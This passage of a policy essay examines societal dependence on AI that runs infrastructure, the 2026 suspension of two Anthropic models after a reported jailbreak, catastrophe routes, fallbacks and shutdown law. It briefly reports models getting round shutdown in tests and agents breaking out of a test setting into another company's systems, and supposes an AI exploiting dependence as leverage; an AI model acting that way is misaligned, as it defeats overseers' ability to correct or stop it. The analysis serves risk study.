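In June 2026 government action led to a much faster suspension, this time of two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

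Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* puts the order at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable a short message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 that evening. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model, meaning one whose safeguards users could get round, and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

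Organisations that relied on Mythos lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Within two days of the ban, more than a hundred executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift it, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Other Claude models stayed available, but a writer at ServeTheHome had to abandon a development project because the older models were much less accurate at it. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* warned that some work might go back to people, but described the immediate effect as limited because Fable had been live for only three days. Customers had little claim to compensation because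 Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend, without liability, a service that the law prohibits, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out.

People stopped, corrected and restarted the AI models in under three weeks. The government let Mythos return first, on 26 June, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Everyone else got Fable back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

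A model that had been in use for three days was gone within five hours, while the Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, which it had used for over a year. The contrast fits the fourth premise, but length of use was not the only difference. In June the supplier switched off its own product, whereas the Pentagon chose to phase Claude out gradually and had to rebuild software around the new models.

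The June order was also supposed to be partial, covering only foreign nationals, but American users lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart quickly enough. To restrict an AI for some users while others keep working, the operator has to build a way to separate them before the order arrives.

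## From dependence to catastrophe

When the government suspended Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, customers who relied on them were inconvenienced for under three weeks. The fifth premise concerns much worse harm that is both severe and lasting. Dependence by itself does no harm while the service keeps running, so something else has to happen, and there are three main possibilities. The AI might fail in many places at once. Someone might threaten to interrupt the service to get what they want. Or people might lose their influence gradually, with no single event to mark the loss. These routes rest on different assumptions, so an argument for one does not establish the others.

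### The AI stops working

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe an extreme version of the first route. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. They consider transformative AI (TAI), which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and suppose that it has taken over the world's main decisions, possibly because people handed them over. They list five ways this could end badly. In the first three, the AI has the wrong goal, so it ignores people, leaves out something they need, or provides something that kills them. In the fourth, the side effects of rapid growth build up until they become deadly. They call the fifth "The TAI Stops Working".

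By then, in this scenario, people depend on the AI to survive and no longer understand new technology. The AI has replaced human-built machines with factories and computers that only it can run or repair. It then stops, perhaps because it has altered itself to receive its reward without doing anything, or because it expects a future it would rather avoid. People have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level and amid violence. Growiec and Prettner say that, depending on the state of the world at the time, this "may or may not be an existential threat", meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They add that the AI would do no harm if it stopped immediately after taking over, before people came to depend on it.

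The scenario goes far beyond the five premises by assuming that automation is complete and worldwide and that no person can operate the equipment. A grid company that lost its AI today would still have generators, switches and manuals made for people. The scenario therefore describes where dependence could lead after decades of entrenchment, not what would happen if an existing AI stopped.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the overall probability of disaster as

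p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that it is misaligned. The last term, p₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 0.5, the first part comes to 12.5% and the second to 6.25%. They place the AI that stops working in the second part, among the AIs that cannot correct their goals.

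An AI with excellent goals that it can correct could still stop because of a bad software update or a shortage of parts for its computers. In the best outcome that Growiec and Prettner consider, people depend on the AI just as heavily, but the model sets the risk of extinction from it to zero. Their survival formula can be adapted to include such failures. If the AI has a constant chance m of failing for good each year, the probability that it still runs after t years is e^(−mt), and the average time until it fails is 1/m. With m at 0.5%, the average is 200 years, but there is a 39% chance of failure within a century. Fifteen years of perfect service would be weak evidence against a risk this small, because an AI with that failure rate has a 93% chance of lasting that long.

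### One fault in many places

Failure could also come from many smaller systems. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services under the same conditions, from propagation, in which one service brings down another. Suppose forty utilities use the same AI model and it misjudges an unusual heatwave. Grid operators buy too little power and water companies pump too little water on the same day, and neighbouring regions cannot help because they have made the same mistake. This would be a common-mode failure, like the one that stopped both of NATS's flight-plan systems in 2023.

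Failures can spread between systems, as they did in Italy's blackout of September 2003. The loss of power stations disabled parts of the communications network that controlled other stations, which then failed too. Nearly the whole country lost power, but engineers restored it within a day because the equipment was mostly undamaged and the crews knew how to restart it. Neither condition is certain to hold after an AI has run a grid for decades.

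An AI that keeps running but makes the same error everywhere could do more damage than one that stops, because people notice a shutdown at once. However, an error that kills people also becomes obvious, and operators can then switch to a fallback if they have one. This route ends in catastrophe only if the failure is widespread and there is too little fallback capacity to keep people alive until a replacement is working.

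### Who could threaten an interruption

The second route is blackmail, which does not require a fault. Suppose someone threatens to interrupt a service, the interruption would cost its users C, and they think there is a probability r that the threat is real. If they consider only this one threat, they do better to give in whenever the demand costs them less than rC. In the earlier example of a $24 billion shutdown, they would pay up to $2.4 billion if r were 10%. In the better-prepared region, where a shutdown would cost $1.4 billion, they would pay up to $140 million. A good fallback therefore reduces how much a blackmailer can extract, as well as the cost of stopping a faulty AI.

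Repeated threats give people a reason to end their dependence on whoever makes them. Russian pipeline gas made up more than 40% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. Russia cut most deliveries after it invaded Ukraine, and by 2023 the share was about 8%. Prices soared and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms, but Europe found other suppliers and used less gas. This kind of leverage usually lasts only until people find a replacement, unless whoever holds it can stop them.

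A threat can do damage before anyone carries it out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if people heard that the AI routing payments and freight might go offline, they could empty the shops while it was still running.

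A company that owns an essential AI could threaten its customers, but it would lose their business, and a government might override it, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic. The company would have more leverage over a small foreign country that has few other suppliers and no power over the company. Even then, the likelier abuses are high prices and bad terms, which fall far short of catastrophe.

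A state that can give the company orders is more dangerous than the company, because it may value a political concession more than lost sales. The American order of June 2026 was not a threat to anyone, but a foreign government whose power grid had run on the suspended models would have had no say in it. A state that used this power as a weapon would risk retaliation and give every other customer a reason to leave. It could do the most harm in a war, when it might accept both consequences.

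### What the evidence shows about a misaligned AI

To exploit people's dependence on it, a misaligned AI would need a lasting aim beyond any single task, an understanding of what people needed from it, and the ability to withhold the service, as well as a desire to keep running. Its operators would also have to be unable to correct it. There is evidence about only some of these conditions.

In the tests by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, some models got round a shutdown to finish their task, though clearer instructions nearly eliminated this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test setting and into another company's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

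These results show that some AI systems will cross a boundary that stands between them and a goal, so an operator cannot assume that an AI will keep to its written permissions. But nobody depended on the models in the shutdown tests, and the agents that broke out in July were not bargaining over a service. Whether an AI would use people's dependence on it as leverage against them is still a matter of inference.

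An explicit threat would settle any dispute about whether an AI was dangerous, so a capable misaligned AI might gain more by continuing to do its job well. That makes blackmail less likely than films suggest, but it also makes misalignment harder to notice.

Leverage of any kind leads to catastrophe through one of the other two routes. Either someone carries out the threat and the service fails, or people keep giving in until they can no longer refuse.

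### Gradual disempowerment

In the scenario of the infrastructure AI, people come to need the machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are concerned with the reverse process, in which economies and governments cease to need people. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
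2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
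5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Governments that depend on taxes need productive citizens, and rulers need soldiers and officials who will obey. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin. Workers began a general strike that cut off the city's water, gas and electricity, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the new government collapsed within days. If an AI had been running the utilities and the ministries, refusing to work would have done much less to stop the new government.

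Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while making fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either can happen without an AI plotting against anyone, because firms and governments adopt AI for the advantages it brings. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

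Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This supports the third claim better than the sixth. Several oil-rich monarchies give their citizens little political power but generous incomes, which resembles relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive the change. However, Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that can do without people altogether, and no rentier state has been able to do that.

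### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises three objections. The first is a guess that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if the guess is right, a tenth of a large risk could still be worth worrying about.

The second is that handing decisions to AI may be good. People are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI could help them get more of what they want. Chin and colleagues leave room for this. They think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, as long as people can still change their goals.

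The third is that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. They often do, but relative disempowerment would happen while incomes rose and public services improved, so voters might see little to fix. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect disempowerment earlier, such as measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AIs make.

A related argument is that if everyone had an AI that faithfully served them, the AIs would warn people about the drift and help them prevent it. In a discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a member of Kulveit's team replied that even perfectly loyal AIs might not solve problems that require people to act together. Countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree because each fears that sharing power would leave it weaker. The replier was unsure and said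 the question was whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has settled. It also matters whom the AIs serve, since companies and governments deploy most of the powerful ones.

Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which disempowerment reinforces itself and few in which it provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a loss that is both global and permanent seems unlikely.

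Soldiers suppressed the machine-breakers, while the screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios needed scripts. Resistance works best while people are still needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Jedlička is more convincing in arguing that people would not accept the change quietly, but a violent struggle over AI could itself be a catastrophe. Jedlička also suggests that workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. If so, some people would resist switching it off.

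### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes sudden from slow routes to catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its future. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. People could cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. A shock that a healthier society would survive can then make this one collapse.

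Dependence on an infrastructure AI has features of both the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. It builds up over years, as in the accumulative hypothesis, but the harm could arrive on a single day. Growiec and Prettner call their first three failures decisive and the fourth accumulative, and do not classify the case where the AI stops working. On Kasirzadeh's account, the AI's stopping would be the trigger, and entrenchment would be the slow weakening that made it fatal.

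The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage would cause collapse. A run of bad years could be a decline towards collapse or a rough period that society will survive. Dependence is easier to measure than most of the weaknesses in her scenario, but even a yearly drill on the fallback would not show how close society was to collapse.

### How severe the harm could be

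Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, including deaths from the storm itself. That is about 0.09% of the population. The same rate worldwide would mean more than seven million deaths.

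A worldwide failure would probably be deadlier, because Puerto Rico received outside help and this time there would be no unaffected region to send it. Water and communications might also be down everywhere at once. A death rate ten times Puerto Rico's would kill over 70 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it.

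A failure would come close to causing human extinction only if food production and distribution broke down for long enough to cause mass starvation, and wars might also have to follow.

### Whether the harm would last

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanent harm needs its own explanation. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and the lasting loss of people's influence over their future. Showing that a disaster could happen does not show that it would lead to any of these. Nor does a failure to recover within twenty years prove that recovery is impossible. They write the total probability of a permanent outcome as

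P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes after a catastrophe. In the illustration at the start, the five steps together had a probability of about 0.33. Someone who accepted that figure and put Q at 95% would get 0.33 × 0.05, or about 1.7%, from the first term. The second term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no disaster to recover from.

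History gives good reasons to think Q is high. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of 1945, although bombing had ruined many of their cities. Societies also survive the loss of archives. In 1922 an explosion and fire in Dublin destroyed most of Ireland's public records, including nearly all the census returns from 1821 to 1851. The Irish state continued to function, although historians have reconstructed only part of the collection from copies held elsewhere and much of the rest is permanently lost.

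However, Germany and Japan still had most of their engineers and technical knowledge, and they soon received American aid. Recovery after a long dependence on AI would be harder if the engineers had never learned the work and only the AI held the manuals. The studies of doctors and pilots suggest that lost skills often return with practice, but these engineers would be learning the work for the first time.

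Post-Roman Britain is a more worrying precedent. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that the Roman economy was so specialised that people relied on distant producers and lost the local skills to replace them. When it broke down, Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level, and potters there stopped using the wheel for centuries. His account of dependence is close to the second and fourth premises, though historians disagree about how complete the collapse was. Even so, the loss was not permanent, and people on the Continent still had many of the skills that Britain had lost.

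A smaller case shows how rebuilding can work when most of the skills and records are gone. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, but officials had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Engineers relearned it after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra spending. They discovered that the old method had depended on an impurity that the original makers did not know was important. The engineers had working laboratories, a steady power supply and a sample of the finished product to study. A society trying to restart its water, power and chemical industries together would have fewer advantages.

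A failure would cause permanent collapse only if the knowledge needed to recover were missing nearly everywhere. That seems unlikely while countries use different systems and millions of technical books exist on paper. It would become more likely if one AI ran everything, only that AI could operate the new machines, and nobody kept the old ones. Growiec and Prettner assume these conditions.

If people gradually lose their influence, the firms, officials and AI systems that hold it have reasons to keep it, whereas nobody is trying to prevent people from rebuilding after an AI has stopped. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. Past losses of freedom have been reversible partly because rulers needed their subjects, as Kapp discovered. Gradual disempowerment could therefore leave people comfortable but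 unable to regain their influence, while an AI failure could kill many more people and still be easier to recover from.

### Which routes need a misaligned AI

| Route | Is misalignment necessary? | What the route needs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails everywhere | No | A fault shared by many services, and too little fallback capacity |
| A company or state threatens an interruption | No | An owner or government able to order one, and customers with no quick replacement |
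| The AI threatens an interruption | Yes | An AI with lasting aims of its own that operators cannot correct |
| People slowly lose influence | No | Institutions that no longer need people, and too little resistance |

Misalignment could make any of these worse, but only the third row requires it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen after the AI is built, in deciding how society uses it and making sure people's needs are met.

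Better alignment would help more on some routes than on others. It would make blackmail by an AI less likely, and an AI that cared about people's interests might warn them that their fallback was decaying. It would not prevent a power failure at the AI's data centre. An AI that always obeyed its owner could even worsen the threat from a company or a state, because it would carry out an order to cut off a city's water that human engineers might have refused.

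## Keeping the ability to stop

A well-aligned AI might warn operators that their fallback was decaying, but someone would still have to pay to restore it. Operators can use the formula for the cost of stopping, C = v(1 − f)R, as a rough guide to spending the money. In the earlier example, where a region has a 20% fallback and needs 30 days to replace the AI, a stop costs $24 billion. Ten more percentage points of fallback capacity would cut that cost by $3 billion, and replacing the AI one day sooner would cut it by $0.8 billion. The region should therefore buy the extra capacity unless the same money could shorten the replacement by about four days. Each improvement makes the other less valuable. Once the fallback delivers 80% of normal service, replacing the AI a day sooner saves only $0.2 billion.

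The formula does not cover records that an AI could lose or corrupt. It also leaves out correcting an AI while it runs, which would often make a shutdown unnecessary. Operators need separate measures for both.

### Fallbacks that crews use

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the control centres took months to recover fully. The crews could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Power might have taken longer to restore on a more automated grid.

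The most detailed official advice on keeping such options open for AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set in advance the minimum performance below which the older system takes over, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency plans. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

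The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. They suggest training crews to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. However, they do not ask operators to measure how much of the service a crew could deliver without the AI, and all the guidance is voluntary.

CI Fortify, a CISA initiative to help essential services survive cyberattacks during an international conflict, comes closer to such a test. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported in May that the initiative asks operators to practise replacing systems and switching to manual ones. According to SecurityWeek, the goal is to keep essential services going for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks. Although CI Fortify is not about AI, a water plant that disconnects from the internet also loses any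 AI that runs on a vendor's computers, so a drill while disconnected would also test what happens when that AI stops.

In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a guide to isolation with CISA and other partners. Under the guide, operators first identify the systems and networks the service needs to run. They then list the customers who need the service most, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target for them in megawatts or gallons per day. Such a target makes a small fallback more valuable. If the fallback can supply 20% of normal power, and that power goes to hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges, it will probably prevent much more than 20% of the harm, in which case the formula overstates the harm from stopping.

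The guide also recommends isolating all the vital systems in one test, because testing only some of them may not reveal everything they depend on. A control room might turn out to need a login server or a clock signal from the company's office network. Operators should keep a paper copy of the plan. Isolation has its own risks, since disconnected systems miss security updates and staff may bring in infected files on memory sticks. In a real crisis, operators would also compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals.

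A fallback costs money every year and decays if nobody uses it. For this reason, NATS, the British air traffic company, decided not to employ enough staff to type in most flight plans by hand. Some operators could avoid much of the waste by making the fallback part of normal service. Suppose a water company has ten similar pumping stations, and an AI saves it $10 million a year in electricity. If the stations took turns running without the AI, one at a time, the company would give up about $1 million of the savings, and its crews would stay in practice. This works for services with many similar units, but not for air traffic control, where working by hand cut capacity by more than 90%.

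Google has gone further with Chubby, a system that many of its programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers built services that could not run without it. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, the company therefore takes Chubby down on purpose in any quarter in which it has been more reliable than its target. The outage exposes unreasonable dependence while it is still easy to fix. A grid operator could not black out a city as a test, but it could withdraw the AI's advice for an afternoon. Even drills need care, since the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a badly run test of its emergency power supply.

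### Exit plans and second suppliers

When the Pentagon removed Claude, changing the model took minutes, but rebuilding the software around it took months. An operator can shorten that work by using a common interface, a standard way for any controller to read the sensors and send commands. Another model or a conventional controller could take over without new wiring or a rewrite of the surrounding software. CISA and its partners also advise operators to ask vendors whether a product works without a constant internet connection, and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features themselves. An open-weight model, which an operator can download and run on its own computers, gives further protection because the supplier cannot withdraw it.

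Finance has the most developed rules for leaving a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys a computing service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plan. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

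A similar rule for water and power companies would directly reduce R, the replacement time. It would help most when an operator leaves for ordinary reasons, such as a price rise or a supplier's bankruptcy. The transition period would not help an operator leaving because the AI had become dangerous, and a tested exit plan that assumes six months of cooperation from the vendor could give false confidence. An exit plan for an AI should therefore include a version in which the old system stops on the first day.

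Banks have to plan for their own failure as well as their suppliers'. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how the authorities could wind them down without a general panic. A bank has to show which of its operations the economy cannot do without, and how those would continue while the rest closed. In April 2016, regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks. In December they found Wells Fargo's revised plan still inadequate and barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the plan. A regulator could treat an AI vendor the same way, letting it keep its present cities but take on no new ones until it had shown how each present city could manage without it.

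When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss regulators had a plan ready to wind it down, but the government instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with public guarantees. The finance minister said afterwards that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. A shutdown plan can reduce the harm from stopping a system and still leave officials unwilling to stop it, especially if nobody has ever carried out a plan of that size.

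### When the replacement has the same faults

A second supplier is little help if its AI makes the same mistakes. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations that look independent may share models, training data, software libraries or cloud providers, so one flaw could affect all of them. Programs written by separate teams can also fail in the same way. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. They ran each version on a million test cases, and several versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain.

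Language models can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running a water plant, but these results suggest that choosing the two best models on the market is a poor way to get two independent opinions.

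Even a modest overlap in faults makes a backup much less protective. Suppose a main system and its backup each give a dangerous command on 1% of unusual days. If their faults are unrelated, both will do so on 0.01% of those days. If they share a tenth of their faults, the figure is about 0.11%, or eleven times as high.

A conventional controller with fixed rules is in one respect a better backup than a more capable AI, because its faults are less likely to match those of the AI it replaces, though it will run the plant less efficiently. Operators who choose a second AI instead can replay past emergencies through both systems and compare the mistakes. They should do this before they need the backup, because in a crisis they may have no time to find out that both systems misread the same sensor.

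### Taking away power over records

An AI may be the only holder of data, be able to alter it, be the only one able to interpret it, and act on it in real time. Operators can remove the first three of these powers fairly cheaply if they act before the AI takes over.

An AI no longer has sole custody of data if people hold an independent copy in an open format and can restore it. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the main database by mistake. The company had five ways of backing up or copying its data, and none of them was working properly. It recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier, and lost everything entered since. To find out whether a seed catalogue is safe, a curator should therefore use the copy to rebuild it on a separate computer, and check some of the entries against packets in the cold store.

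Archivists can prevent the AI from altering the original records by denying it permission to write to them. It can send its proposed corrections to a separate program, which stores each one beside the original reading, with the date and the reason. If the corrections are wrong, people can discard them and still have the original measurements. Nobody could review millions of corrections one by one, so the people in charge should also compare a sample of corrected values with readings from instruments that the AI does not handle.

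CISA and its partners recommend a related arrangement for industrial data, mainly to keep out hackers. The plant's own systems send data to the AI, which has no standing access to the network where the controls are. This also protects the plant's records from the AI's mistakes. But an AI that can only receive data cannot adjust a pump, so operators who want it to control equipment automatically have to give up some of this protection.

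It is harder to prevent the AI from becoming the only interpreter of an archive, because the knowledge needed to read one is partly in people's heads. Climatologists could require every correction to follow a rule written in ordinary program code, which a person can read and run without the AI. Once a year, a small team could use the code to rebuild part of the temperature record from the raw readings. If their result differed from the AI's version, they would know that the AI was doing something the rules did not describe. The requirement might make the record less accurate, because it would exclude corrections too complex to write down in this way.

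If the AI also acts on the data in real time, operators need a working fallback as well.

### Making an AI easier to correct

People who are unwilling to switch an AI off still have control of it if they can correct it while it runs. Limiting the AI's permissions helps them keep this ability. Stix and colleagues advise operators to decide first whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure is, and to ask how a failure could spread to connected systems. They also recommend comparing the benefit of less human oversight with the harm the extra permissions could allow. They expect future AIs might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access, so the person at the control desk should not be able to widen the AI's permissions alone.

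Human approval is a weak limit when the people approving are tired or trust the AI too much. Physical limits do not depend on anyone's attention. A relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure protects a pipe whatever command the AI sends, and a mechanical governor can keep a turbine below a dangerous speed. These devices guard against accidents that engineers foresaw, but they would not prevent an AI from dividing scarce water unfairly between districts while keeping every pipe at a safe pressure.

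Developers can also train an AI to accept correction. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a constitution published on 22 January 2026. Under it, Claude should generally give priority to safety when aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction or shutdown through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. The company also writes that giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid doing so for now.

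A constitution describes the behaviour a developer wants, but only testing can show how far the training has worked. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when Anthropic and a customer disagree about safety, so a water company that rented such a model might find that it accepts the vendor's corrections over its own. Training an AI to accept correction also does not change the consequences of stopping it. If the AI runs a city's water supply, the city loses its water even if the AI shuts down as soon as someone asks.

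### The law in December 2026

Several legislatures have considered whether people must be able to switch off an AI that runs infrastructure, but few have dealt with what happens to the service afterwards.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is difficult for an AI that runs infrastructure, because a power grid has no safe state in which nothing balances supply and demand. Article 14 could be read strictly as requiring the provider to ensure that something else takes over, but it does not say so. Article 15 allows providers to use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but does not require them. In *Confronting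 Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) doubt that the duty to make deactivation possible will be effective in practice, and note that the Act does not address AI escaping human control.

It is also unclear whether the Act would treat the AI in the scenario as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that are safety components in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But a recital, an explanatory note that guides interpretation, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. On that reading, an AI that ran the whole grid might fall outside the category because the grid could not work without it.

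In July 2026 the EU narrowed the term further. Under a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not when it is meant only for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A company that sold a grid AI as a way to cut costs could therefore argue that the strict rules do not apply, even if a fault in the AI could black out a region. Regulators and courts have not yet settled when that argument holds.

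The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. So as of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone who supplies AI for a power or water company. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use on the start date, unless someone later changes their design significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The AIs that have been running longest, and may be the most entrenched, could therefore escape the rules.

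As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have protected the right to own and use computers and set rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Anyone deploying such an AI would have had to be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause. Their policy would have had to include a fallback for running the facility without the AI, and they would have had to test the policy and review it every year.

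Legislators removed all three duties before the bill passed. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and to consider a recognised framework when developing it. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty. One framework the Act names, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends having a way to deactivate an AI that misbehaves, but a deployer only has to consider it. The duty applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define, or is a substantial factor in one. The Act also excludes many systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, even if operators always follow the advice.

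The clause on considering disruption closely resembles one in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy it controlled. When ordering a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

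SB 1047 is a rare example of an off-switch rule that takes into account the disruption a shutdown would cause. But the developer is poorly placed to judge that disruption. It may not know which hospitals or water companies use its model, and it is the operators who know what their fallbacks can deliver. The clause also did not say how to weigh the disruption against the danger, so a developer could have used it as a reason to delay. Montana's first version put the duty on the deployer, who has the information. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to report serious safety incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

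| Rule | Must someone be able to stop the AI? | Must someone prepare for life without it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
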